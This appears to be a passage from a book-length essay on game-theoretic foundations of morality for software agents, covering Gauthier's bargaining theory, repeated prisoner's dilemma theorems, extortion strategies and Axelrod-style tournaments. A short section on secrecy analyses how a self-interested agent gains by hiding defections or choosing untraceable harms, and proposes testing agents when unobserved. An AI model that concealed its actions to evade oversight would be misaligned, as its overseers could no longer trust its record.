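In Gauthier's theory, morality consists of the constraints that rational agents would agree to in a hypothetical bargain. Software agents could actually carry out this negotiation. In *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, Nallur and Collier propose a tournament in which agents play a series of different games, such as 100 rounds of one game and then 100 rounds of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent can simulate the consequences of its actions, recognize agents it has met in earlier games, and propose rules of behaviour for the others to accept or reject. Agents that do well survive and reproduce. The code of conduct that most agents still follow at the end counts as that society's ethics.

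Nallur and Collier argue that this is more realistic than choosing a moral theory in advance, since people have never agreed on one and designers cannot foresee every interaction between agents built by different companies. They had no results to report when they made the proposal in 2019. Their design also assumes that agents never break a code they have accepted, which is the part Gauthier found hardest to justify. His argument about constrained maximizers was an attempt to show why a self-interested agent would keep such an agreement.

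The agents might also agree on a code that people find repugnant. Nallur and Collier accept that this could happen, and suggest preventing it with a grammar that cannot express certain codes. But someone must then decide which codes to exclude, which still means choosing a moral theory in advance.

A related theory, morality as cooperation, explains human moral rules as ways of helping groups cooperate. Rules against killing and theft let people trade and work together safely. Some writers on AI hope that advanced agents would arrive at similar rules for similar reasons. In their version, an agent first notices which acts by others help or harm it, then generalizes these into simple rules, and finally asks whether everyone would do better if all agents followed them. Agents negotiate over any remaining disputes and punish free riders. An agent that wanted to turn everything into paperclips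 could still make them, but not by killing or subjugating others, since no group of agents could accept a code that allowed everyone to do that.

The theory may be largely correct about why people have the rules they do without showing that the rules are right. Cooperative groups have also waged war on their neighbours and glorified it. The theory's predictions about machines depend on every agent gaining more from cooperation than from conflict. An agent strong enough to subjugate the others might understand that they would reject its code and still have no reason to care.

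### Those with nothing to offer

Under Gauthier's principle for a fair bargain, each party's concession is the fraction it gives up of the most it could gain compared with having no agreement. The largest concession should be as small as possible. Suppose that one agent could gain up to 8 points from an agreement and another up to 4, and that the second gains 1 point for every 2 the first gives up. Each should give up half, so they gain 4 and 2. But if an agent can contribute nothing that the others want, they can only lose by including it, so there is no bargain to which the principle could apply.

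According to Wikipedia's article on *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier acknowledges that only beings with roughly equal or complementary abilities can expect cooperation to benefit them all, so moral constraints do not protect horses. The same reasoning leaves out people too disabled to reciprocate and people not yet born. It also gives less protection to anyone who is easy to deceive, since an agent has less reason to be honest with a partner who cannot recognize cheating.

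Even parties with something to offer can lose their protection. Suppose two agents would each earn 3 by cooperating, but one is strong enough to take what the other has, so that without cooperation it earns 4 and the weaker agent earns nothing. The stronger agent no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma, because it earns more without cooperation. A constrained maximizer in its position would take everything, as a straightforward maximizer would. So an agent that has always treated its partners well may stop as it becomes more powerful, without any change in its disposition.

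Gauthier does limit what agents may do before they bargain. An agent must not improve its own position by making another worse off than if the two had never interacted. This forbids an agent from robbing its partner and then negotiating from strength. However, the limit applies only between agents who intend to cooperate, so it doesn't protect someone with whom nobody needs to cooperate.

Rawls avoided the problem by imagining that people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Anyone might then be the weaker party, so everyone has a reason to protect that party. But the stronger agent in the example knows who it is, and its own interest gives it no reason to pretend otherwise. Other philosophers treat agreements as only one part of morality and explain duties to the helpless separately. This is plausible, but it gives up on deriving all of morality from self-interest.

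Outsiders may still be safe if someone involved in the bargaining cares about them. A person who loves horses can refuse to cooperate unless horses are protected, and others may agree in order to get that person's help. The designer of an artificial agent can protect outsiders more directly, by making their welfare part of the agent's goal. The agent is then self-interested only in the game theorist's sense that it pursues its own goal, and outsiders are protected because of what the designer chose to value.

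## What is proved about cooperation in repeated games

Gauthier and Danielson set repeated games aside because an agent that cooperates to benefit in later rounds is only being prudent. Whether or not such prudence counts as moral, theorems about repeated games establish when, and on what terms, cooperation benefits agents that care only about their own payoffs.

### Permanent retaliation

Suppose that two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and both play Grudger, which defects for good after a single defection. An agent that keeps cooperating earns R in every round. The next round takes place with probability δ, the one after that with probability δ², and so on, so its expected total is

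R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

An agent that defects now earns T once. From then on its partner always defects, so the best it can do is to defect as well and earn P:

T + δP/(1 − δ)

Comparing the two totals, cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the minimum δ is 2/4, or 1/2. Sigmund (1998) notes in *The Social Life of Automata* that the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). The agents must therefore expect at least two rounds, including the present one. At exactly δ = 1/2, cooperating throughout and defecting now are both worth 6 points. Cooperating for a while and defecting later does not help either, because the same comparison applies in every round.

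In Chicken, an agent facing permanent defection would do better to give in and earn 1, so the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), again 1/2. But the retaliating agent then earns 5 in every round, which gives it a motive to claim that it was wronged. In the Stag Hunt, agents need no threat, because an agent that defects on a cooperator earns 2 points less in that round than it would by cooperating.

Tit for tat punishes less severely, so the game must be expected to last longer for it to sustain cooperation. An agent that defects on it once and then goes back to cooperating earns 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Cooperating is at least as good when 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3, which means the game must have an expected length of at least three rounds.

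Tit for tat also relies on a threat that a self-interested agent has no incentive to carry out. Suppose that both agents play tit for tat and one defects by mistake. If the other retaliates, its payoffs from then on are 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If it lets the defection pass, it earns 3 in every round, which is better whenever δ is above 2/3. Tit for tat sustains cooperation only when δ is at least 2/3, so whenever it does, the agent would rather not retaliate (or is indifferent, at exactly 2/3). Sigmund uses "social norm" only for strategies that an agent has no reason to abandon even after a mistake, provided that everyone else keeps to them, so tit for tat does not qualify.

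### The folk theorem and the choice among equilibria

Retaliation can sustain other arrangements besides mutual cooperation. The folk theorem is the repeated-game counterpart of the result about program equilibria. If δ is high enough, any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of moves could yield can arise in equilibrium, provided that each agent gets more than the payoff its partner could hold it down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that threshold is again 1. The agents follow the agreed pattern, and if either departs from it, both defect from then on.

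The pattern need not be fair. If one agent always cooperates and the other defects in every other round, they again average 1.5 and 4. The exploited agent has the most to gain from defecting when its partner is about to cooperate, since it would get 5 instead of 3 in that round. But it would then earn only 1 in every later round, so it does better to keep cooperating if δ is at least about 0.84. As δ approaches 1, the split can become more unequal, with the exploited agent averaging barely more than 1 and its partner almost 4.33. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at any δ, because neither agent gains by cooperating if the other always defects.

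Self-interested agents can therefore cooperate, but self-interest alone doesn't ensure that they will. A longer future doesn't ensure it either, because it makes both fairness and exploitation easier to sustain.

*Artificial Morality* describes how this changed what theorists ask of ethics. In his early work, Danielson expected ethics to solve problems that game theorists consider impossible, such as cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. Later theorists, including Binmore, treated each equilibrium as a feasible moral norm, in the sense that agents who have settled on it have no reason to leave, and expected ethics only to choose among these norms.

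Standards such as total payoff are safer for choosing an equilibrium than for choosing each move. An agent that maximises the total in every move can be exploited, whereas every candidate equilibrium already includes enough retaliation to protect the agents that follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, constant mutual cooperation gives both the highest total and the highest minimum payoff. In Chicken, mutual cooperation and permanent exploitation tie on total payoff, but mutual cooperation has the higher minimum.

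Someone still has to choose the standard, and an agent that does well in an unequal equilibrium has no selfish reason to accept a fairer one. Feasibility also depends only on the players' own payoffs, so two sellers can sustain a cartel price under the same condition on δ. Parties with no bargaining power are no better off here than under Gauthier's theory.

### Extortion

A memory-one strategy bases each move only on the previous round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating: p₁ after both agents cooperated, p₂ after the agent cooperated and its partner defected, p₃ after the agent defected and its partner cooperated, and p₄ after both defected. Tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0).

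Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that an agent can set its four probabilities so that the two long-run payoffs always satisfy a linear equation of its choosing, within limits, whatever its partner does. They called these strategies zero-determinant, after a determinant that equals zero in the proof. Some of them can force an unfair division on a partner, which theorists had generally assumed no simple strategy of this kind could do.

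Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a shorter proof, which he credits to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund. Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each of the four outcomes, in the same order as the probabilities. In the long run, an agent must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. Therefore

(1 − p₁)v₁ + (1 − p₂)v₂ = p₃v₃ + p₄v₄

The partner can influence how often each outcome occurs, but it cannot break this equation, and the agent alone sets the coefficients.

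Press and Dyson's main example has probabilities of 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. Putting these into the equation and multiplying by 26 gives

4v₁ + 13v₂ = 7v₃

Each agent's surplus is how much more it earns than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. The agent's surplus is 2v₁ − v₂ + 4v₃ and its partner's is 2v₁ + 4v₂ − v₃. Subtracting three times the partner's surplus from the agent's gives −4v₁ − 13v₂ + 7v₃, which is zero by the equation above. So the agent's surplus is always three times its partner's.

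If the partner cooperates in every round, only v₁ and v₃ are above zero, and 4v₁ = 7v₃. The extortioner therefore cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in 4. It earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, while its partner earns (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91, which gives the intended ratio of 3 to 1. This is the most the partner can earn. It could lower the extortioner's payoff by defecting, but only by lowering its own too.

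An extortioner can demand any multiple of its partner's surplus. These are the payoffs when the partner gives in completely:

| Extortioner's surplus as a multiple of its partner's | Extortioner earns | Partner earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal shares) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |
| Unlimited | 4.33 | 1 | 5.33 |

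No extortioner can profitably reach the limit in the last row, because the partner would then gain nothing by cooperating. This limit is also the most unequal division the folk theorem allows.

Extortion works best on a partner that adapts by trial and error. Press and Dyson simulated a partner that repeatedly made small changes to its strategy to increase its own payoff, against an extortioner whose strategy gave it five times its partner's surplus. The partner ended up cooperating fully in every run, though they did not prove that this always happens. An artificial agent that learns only from its own reward is the kind of partner they had in mind.

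A partner that recognises the extortion can refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Human players often resist extortion at a cost to themselves. Resistance cannot win better terms, however, if the extortioner's strategy is fixed. A designer can create this situation by deploying an artificial agent with a strategy it cannot change.

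In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), an online discussion of the result, the writer William Poundstone remarks that almost everyone who wrote about the prisoner's dilemma had taken tit for tat's success as support for ethical values. Extortion undermines that reading. The victim cooperates in every round only out of self-interest, so it would count as perfectly ethical under a definition based on acts, even though it is just giving in to the extortioner. The extortioner also cooperates most of the time, but only as much as it must to keep the victim cooperating.

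Extortioners do badly against one another. If each insists on three times the other's surplus, both surpluses must be zero, so both earn 1. Both players also earn 1 when an extortioner meets tit for tat, because tit for tat always equalizes long-run payoffs. Sigmund and the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak argue in the Edge discussion that extortion therefore defeats itself as it spreads through a population. Their argument offers some reassurance about a society of similar agents, but not about a single weak agent facing an extortioner it cannot avoid. Extortion also requires a high enough probability that the game will continue after each round. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2017) derives a threshold for this probability below which no extortionate strategy exists.

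Other zero-determinant strategies fix the partner's average payoff at a chosen value from 1 to 3. An agent that plays (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4), for example, holds its partner to an average of 2 whatever the partner does. No agent can fix its own payoff in this way. Press sees a hopeful use for these strategies. Two agents that both know the method could agree to set each other's payoff at 3, and each could lower the other's for a while if its own dropped. Neither could gain by breaking the agreement, but without the penalty neither would lose anything by breaking it. For example, an agent that plays (1, 2/3, 1/2, 1/3) gives its partner 3 whatever the partner does, and would itself average 0.5 if the partner always defected.

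### Generosity, partners and rivals

An extortionate strategy takes the larger share of whatever the two agents earn above P, the payoff for mutual defection. A generous strategy accepts the larger share of any shortfall below R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) defines both with the same equation, changing only the reference payoff from P to R.

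The generous counterpart of Press and Dyson's example is the strategy (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11). For every point its partner's average falls below 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, its own average falls three points below. Against an unconditional defector, it averages 0.69 and the defector averages 2.23, which are 2.31 and 0.77 short of 3. The defector scores higher than the generous strategy but would have earned 3 by cooperating, so a selfish partner still has a reason to cooperate.

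Akin asks more broadly which memory-one strategies can stabilise cooperation. He calls a strategy "good" if it starts by cooperating, never ends a run of mutual cooperation, and leaves its partner only one way to average 3 or more, which is for both to average exactly 3. The balance equation leads to an exact test. Since p₁ is 1, it becomes (1 − p₂)v₂ = p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. The partner's average exceeds 3 by 2v₂ − 3v₃ − 2v₄. Multiplying this by 1 − p₂ and substituting gives

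v₃[2p₃ − 3(1 − p₂)] + 2v₄[p₄ − (1 − p₂)]

The partner cannot gain if both brackets are negative, so the conditions for these payoffs are

p₃ < 3(1 − p₂)/2 and p₄ < 1 − p₂

This condition requires that an agent that has just been exploited be sufficiently likely to retaliate. Tit for tat easily meets it, and so does the generous strategy above. Unconditional cooperation does not, because it never retaliates (p₂ = 1).

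Theorists now often call good strategies "partners" and contrast them with "rivals", which never earn less than the other agent in the long run. The table compares six strategies in a game that repeats forever. Each pair of payoffs lists the strategy's own average first.

| Strategy | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | Type | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
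| Always defect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Rival | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Extortion (threefold) | 11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0 | Rival | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |
| Tit for tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Both | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Generous (threefold) | 1, 2/11, 1, 4/11 | Partner | 3, 3 | 0.69, 2.23 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1, 0, 0, 1 | Neither | 3, 3 | 0.5, 3 |
| Always cooperate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Neither | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |

Tit for tat can be both a partner and a rival only because a single early loss doesn't affect an infinite average. If the game is expected to end, no strategy can be both, since a partner must never be the first to defect and a rival must never be the first to cooperate. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. It narrowly fails Akin's test with these payoffs, because an unconditional defector earns an average of 3 against it, as much as a cooperator would.

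Being a partner is the closest this mathematics comes to a decent disposition, and it resembles the conduct of Gauthier's constrained maximizer. But "good" in Akin's sense is a property of incentives, and a good strategy can behave appallingly. If Grudger meets an agent that defects once and then cooperates forever, Grudger defects in every later round, scoring 5 each time while the other agent scores 0. Grudger still counts as good, because the other agent would have done better not to defect.

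A capable agent also doesn't have to treat every opponent the same way. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019) found in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the best performers in a tournament of 204 strategies extorted weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

The results so far assume that agents never make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat agents occasionally make the wrong move, a single mistake makes them take turns defecting, so each alternates between earning 5 and 0. They average 2.5 until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, give the long-run average as (R + S + T + P)/4, or 2.25 with these payoffs, because all four outcomes become equally common. Making mistakes rarer delays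 the decline but does not prevent it. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, had already shown that tit for tat does much worse even at arbitrarily low error rates, and that some unconditional generosity can repair this loss without exposing the agent to exploitation.

Generous tit for tat cooperates after a defection with probability q. A partner that defects once and then cooperates first gains 2 points, getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round it loses 3 points if the agent retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − q. The defection is profitable if 2 > 3(1 − q), so the agent must keep q below 1/3 to deter it.

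The table shows what different amounts of forgiveness achieve. The second column assumes that each agent makes the wrong move 1% of the time, and the other columns ignore mistakes.

| Chance of forgiving a defection | Average when two such agents meet | Partner's gain from defecting once | Unconditional defector earns | Agent earns from the defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | 2.25 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
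| 1/10 | 2.91 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 0 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 2.98 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

A little forgiveness brings most of the benefit, while losses to a defector keep rising in proportion to how often the agent forgives. At this error rate, a cautious designer might reasonably have the agent forgive one defection in ten. Randomness matters because, as Sigmund observes, a partner could exploit forgiveness that followed a regular pattern.

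Win-stay, lose-shift repairs mistakes without any randomness. If one agent defects by accident, it earns 5 and so defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defecting. Both then earn 1, and both switch back to cooperation. The mistake leaves the pair 5 points worse off. But the strategy exploits anyone who doesn't retaliate. If it defects by accident on an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 and keeps defecting until another mistake stops it. Imhof and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it prevents unconditional cooperators from spreading and attracting defectors. A moralist probably wouldn't praise an agent for taking advantage of a partner it had discovered by accident to be harmless.

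Contrite tit for tat seems more decent. It keeps track of which agent is in good standing, and an agent that defects without provocation accepts one round of punishment before both resume cooperating. The pair loses only 2 points from a mistake, and an unconditional defector can exploit the strategy only once. However, the strategy works only if both agents agree about what happened. If one wrongly believes that the other defected, it retaliates. The other considers this unprovoked and retaliates too, and they keep punishing each other because each believes it is justified.

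People often settle such disputes by asking a third party to judge them. ASU News' *Reciprocal cooperation is not just a game* reports Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd's argument that this practice helps explain why reciprocity is prominent among humans but rare among other animals.

A longer memory may also make it easier for a strategy to be both forgiving and safe. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* used a supercomputer search to find that a tiny fraction of deterministic strategies with a three-round memory act as both partners and rivals. One of them is simple enough to describe in plain language. The result assumes that agents value payoffs in the distant future as much as present ones.

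### Where the incentive weakens

The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation only while retaliation remains possible. If self-interested agents know which round is the last, they have no incentive to cooperate in any round. Even without a fixed end, a self-interested agent facing Grudger has reason to defect once it learns that the chance of another round has fallen below one-half. This applies to an agent that knows its partner is about to be shut down or replaced.

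Secrecy has a similar effect. Suppose that Grudger notices each defection only with probability d. Defecting once still gains 2 points, but the expected loss of future cooperation shrinks in proportion to d. Repeating the earlier calculation, cooperation now requires

δ ≥ 1/(1 + d)

The expected number of rounds must therefore be at least 1 + 1/d. This minimum is 2 if the partner notices every defection, 11 if it notices one in ten, and 101 if it notices one in a hundred. An agent that cooperates only for its own benefit also has a reason to lower d, by hiding its actions or choosing harms that nobody can trace. An agent that values its partner's welfare has no such reason, so we can distinguish the two by testing whether they defect when unobserved, but not by looking at their ordinary record.

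Cooperation is harder still to sustain in large groups. Suppose that each member can contribute 1 point to a pot, which grows by half and is then divided equally among everyone. If all members stop contributing for good after a single failure to contribute, the required δ rises from 1/3 for two agents to 0.64 for sixteen, and never exceeds 2/3. A large group can therefore still have an incentive to cooperate, provided that everyone sees every failure and nobody makes a mistake. But if each of sixteen agents accidentally fails to contribute 1% of the time, a failure occurs about once every seven rounds, and permanent retaliation soon ends cooperation for all of them. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* attributes the difficulty to how little control one player has over the others. If an agent in the group of sixteen stops contributing to punish one defector,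 it takes just as much from each of the fourteen members who did nothing wrong, whereas in a pair it would hurt only the partner that wronged it.

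## Tournaments and evolutionary simulations

The folk theorem allows so many equilibria that a designer cannot use it to choose an agent's strategy. The best choice depends on the other agents' strategies, and researchers study this dependence by holding tournaments between programs. In evolutionary simulations, successful strategies also multiply and unsuccessful ones die out.

### Axelrod's tournaments

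Robert Axelrod invited academics and members of the public to submit programs for two repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which he reported in 1980. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and one that cooperated at random half the time. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the program with the highest average won. The first tournament had 14 entries, and the entrants knew how long each game would last. In the second, 63 programs played games of five different lengths, which the entrants did not know in advance. Axelrod drew the lengths from a distribution in which every move had a 0.346% chance of being the last. The probability of continuing after each move was therefore 0.9965, far above the 2/3 needed for tit for tat to sustain cooperation.

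Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won both tournaments without outscoring its partner in any game. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it can exploit a partner at most as often as that partner has already exploited it. It won because most of its games contained long stretches of mutual cooperation, while less cooperative programs kept provoking retaliation.

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. It is "nice", meaning that it never defects first. It retaliates against defection, forgives a partner that starts cooperating again, and is simple enough for partners to understand. He also thought that not envying a partner's higher score was an advantage.

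Readers understandably took this as moral advice, because its vocabulary is moral and it seemed to carry unusual authority, having come from a contest in which every entrant was trying to win. Axelrod also used the model to explain why some soldiers in the trenches of the First World War avoided shooting to kill as long as the enemy did the same. Arnold (2013), in *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, points out that the historical study Axelrod relied on, by Tony Ashworth, had already explained these truces by an intricate set of causes, including empathy and the wish to survive. A model that contains only payoffs omits empathy, which is the part of the explanation that most people would call moral.

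### The second tournament, rebuilt

The code for Axelrod's first tournament is lost, as is the final code that ran the second, but the programs entered in the second survive. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) started from a single file of Fortran, an early programming language, on a web page last updated in 1996. They removed the page's formatting, made the few changes that modern compilers required and gave each strategy its own file. They then wrote a Python interface that calls the original functions and supplies what each needs to choose a move, such as the partner's last move, the turn number and both scores. This let them avoid rewriting strategies from incomplete descriptions, which could have introduced errors. They also had to infer one of the five game lengths, because Axelrod listed only 63, 77, 151 and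 308 moves. He gave the average as 151, so the missing length must have been about 156.

Some of the programs make random choices, and Axelrod's published result came from a single tournament. Knight and colleagues ran their tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat averaged 2.878 points a round and won about 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in Axelrod's tournament, averaged 2.861 and won about 31%. With different random numbers, Axelrod might well have announced a different winner. Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat, but it can break out of cycles of retaliation. Every 25 turns it also checks whether its partner seems to be playing at random or mostly defecting, and if so it starts to defect.

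The ranking stayed close to the original. Of the 63 programs, 40 changed places, usually by no more than three. Danny Champion's program fell furthest, from second to twelfth. Its code never reset its count of the partner's cooperative moves, so the count could carry over from one game to the next. Knight and colleagues corrected the fault, but nobody knows whether it had affected Axelrod's results.

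They also explain why tit for tat did so well. Entrants to the second tournament knew that it had won the first, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated with it. On average, programs cooperated 75% of the time. To test how secure tit for tat's position was, Knight and colleagues added every possible combination of one to four newcomers from a pool of 209 other strategies, which made nearly 79 million tournaments. Tit for tat won 85% of those with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four.

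Tit for tat did less well when they changed the conditions or the field more drastically:

| Field | Average cooperation | Winner | Tit for tat's rank | Borufsen's program's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 63 | 75% | Tit for tat | 1 | 2 |
| The original 63, with 1% of moves flipped by accident | 65% | Another original entry | Below 10 | 10 |
| The original 63 plus entrants from a 2012 tournament | 73% | A generous zero-determinant strategy | 4 | 2 |
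| All 272 strategies | 63% | A lookup table produced by simulated evolution | Below 16 | 16 |

The test with accidental moves is a little unfair, as Knight and colleagues acknowledge, because the entrants might have planned for mistakes if the rules had mentioned them.

In the largest tournament, 11 of the top 15 strategies came from automated training rather than human design. They cooperated strongly with one another but seemed to exploit weaker strategies. To explain such results, Knight and colleagues use principles from later research. Two of these, being "a little envious" and not being afraid to be clever, contradict Axelrod's advice. The others are closer to his advice. They are to be nice when games are long or free of mistakes, to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and to adapt to how cooperative the other players are.

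In a blog post of the same title (2025), Knight attributes tit for tat's repeated victories to a field that suited it rather than to its strength, and says that generalising from that field "is a mistake". But the field of 272 strategies is hardly more natural. It contains whatever contributors to an open-source library chose to write, including many weak strategies that clever ones can exploit. A designer could reasonably conclude that reciprocity works well among capable partners, but neither field gives an agent a selfish reason to be decent to a partner that will not retaliate.

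### Programs that favour their own kind

The blog post *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004) describes how a team from the University of Southampton beat tit for tat in a 2004 competition by entering a group of programs that worked together. Each program opened with a known series of five to ten moves so that teammates could recognise each other. When two teammates met, one then defected for the rest of the game while the other cooperated, which earned the defector 5 points a round and the cooperator nothing. The team's programs defected against all others. Two programs that both cooperated would have earned 6 points a round between them, but the competition rewarded the best individual score.

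Although a helper's behaviour towards its teammate looks like extreme altruism, the same people had written both programs and needed only one of them to win. The post argues that such an arrangement could not survive evolution, because the helpers gain nothing from it. A mutant that defected against its masters and played tit for tat with everyone else would do better than a helper, and the masters would do badly without helpers. That argument does not apply to software that its owner keeps deploying. A company with a thousand agents could sacrifice 900 of them to benefit the rest for as long as this was profitable.

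Recognition signals can also arise without anyone planning them. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, simulated contests between every pair of 164 strategies, in populations of 2 to 14 agents. At each step, all the agents play one another. The simulation then copies one agent, chosen with a probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random. This continues until only one strategy is left. In a population of ten, a single newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage would take over 10% of the time. A strategy that takes over more often than this is a good invader, and one that newcomers displace less often than this is a good resister.

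The researchers trained three of the strategies for this process, and two of these developed a handshake that the researchers had not programmed. One opens with two cooperative moves and a defection, then cooperates only if its partner opened the same way. The other cooperates once and defects twice when it meets a copy of itself, and then both cooperate. It defects against nearly every other strategy. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each agent loses only 2 points during the first handshake, in the single round when both defect.

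The strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes. The best invaders had been trained before the study to earn as much as possible, and strong invaders in general never defected first but retaliated to varying degrees. Selection therefore rewarded something like Axelrod's virtues in invaders and something more like tribalism in defenders. An agent with a handshake ignores how its partner treats others, and it will defect on a stranger that does not know the signal, even one that would have cooperated forever. This resembles Aaronson's imaginary majority, whose members are kind to one another and cruel to anyone with a long nose.

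*Super-additive cooperation* reports a similar division in a model of agents that interact repeatedly and belong to competing groups. Repeated interaction alone produced an uncooperative form of reciprocity, as did group competition alone. When both were present, agents could evolve to start generously with members of their own group and respond to generosity with greater generosity. With members of other groups, they gave little at first and less over time.

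Agents that all reciprocate can also end up in conflict. Sethi and Somanathan had shown that many kinds of reciprocal preference can survive evolution, but suspected that fewer would survive competition with one another. Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, tested this conjecture with evolutionary models in which agents with different reciprocal preferences competed in a variety of games. He found that reciprocity was necessary for the best possible cooperation but did not guarantee it. Sometimes agents raced for what he calls the "moral high ground", and sometimes their preferences changed in unstable cycles. When he programmed explicit mechanisms of reciprocity, hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others.

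Ten years earlier, Danielson had defended his reciprocal cooperator partly because it would rid a population of exploiters, but in the later models the exploiters were themselves cooperators. He concluded that societies built on reciprocity are likely to be complex, resistant to change and worse than they could be.

### Moral theories as competitors

All these researchers let strategies compete and then considered whether the winners looked moral. In *Morality: A Battle Royale*, a preliminary draft, Studtmann, Gouri Suresh and Wiedenbeck (2024) instead made moral theories the competitors. Three of the five basic rules, utilitarianism, deontology and maximin, correspond respectively to the total, full universalization and worst-off standards described earlier. The other two are selfishness, which maximises the agent's own payoff, and empathy, which maximises the partner's.

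The researchers also tested every combination of these rules. An agent with a combined rule chooses a principle along with each move and values the move by that principle. The abstract refers to 32 theories, but the five basic rules and 26 combinations make 31. The researchers tested all 961 pairings (31 × 31), running 100,000 rounds of symmetric two-player, two-move games for each, with payoffs drawn at random between −1 and 1. They found the equilibria of each game, treated them as equally likely, and recorded the agents' actual payoffs.

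The table shows how some of the rules performed. The last column gives the share of the population that follows each rule once the mix of rule-followers and selfish agents has settled.

| Rule | Share of the maximum payoff when both agents follow it | Share of a population with selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism + deontology | 94.5% | 37% |
| Deontology + maximin | 90.2% | 37% |
| Selfishness + utilitarianism + deontology | 88.9% | 44% |
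| Selfishness + deontology | 86.0% | 60% |
| Deontology | 72.7% | 25% |
| Utilitarianism | 72.7% | Cannot persist |
| Selfishness | 60.5% | – |
| Maximin | 49.6% | Cannot persist |

In direct encounters, selfish agents earned more than agents that followed any other rule. But they did badly against one another, which allowed eight of the other rules to persist. All eight include deontology, so Studtmann and colleagues consider it essential to morality. They call utilitarianism with deontology the "optimific champion", meaning the rule with the best results if everyone follows it, and selfishness with deontology the "realist's champion".

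In the prisoner's dilemma, the realist's champion strangely cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. If its partner is selfish and will defect, the agent's best move under the selfish principle is to defect, which is worth 1. Cooperating is worth 3 under the deontological principle, because each agent would get 3 if both cooperated. The agent chooses the move with the higher value, so it cooperates and earns 0 while its partner earns 5. If its partner will cooperate, defecting is worth 5 under the selfish principle, so the agent defects. *Homo moralis* also treats defectors better than cooperators when its degree of morality is between 1/3 and 1/2.

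This agent recovers its losses in other games. Under the deontological principle, cooperating in the Stag Hunt is worth 5 whatever the partner does, so the agent always cooperates. A selfish partner's best reply is to cooperate too, and both earn 5. Two selfish agents playing the same game have three equilibria, and they average about 2.6 if the three are equally likely.

The ranking therefore depends on how often each type of game occurs. When all four payoffs are random, only one game in twelve is a prisoner's dilemma. If agents played only prisoner's dilemmas, selfish agents would earn more than the realist's champion against every partner, and the champion would die out. Studtmann and colleagues say that using random payoffs limits what they can conclude, and they plan to try other ways of choosing payoffs. Readers can easily see that the payoffs are random, but it is much harder to see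 that this makes prisoner's dilemmas rare enough for the champion to succeed.

### Commitments, apologies and evolved rules

Some researchers give simulated agents abilities that people use to manage relationships. Han and Pereira, in *Evolutionary Machine Ethics*, survey their own models of populations in which such abilities can spread if they increase an agent's payoff. They report that cooperation emerged more readily when agents could recognise intentions, make commitments, take revenge, apologise, forgive or feel a simulated form of guilt. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could recognise their partners' intentions did better than win-stay, lose-shift and strategies similar to tit for tat. They also significantly increased cooperation, even when agents made mistakes and lost some payoff by using the ability.

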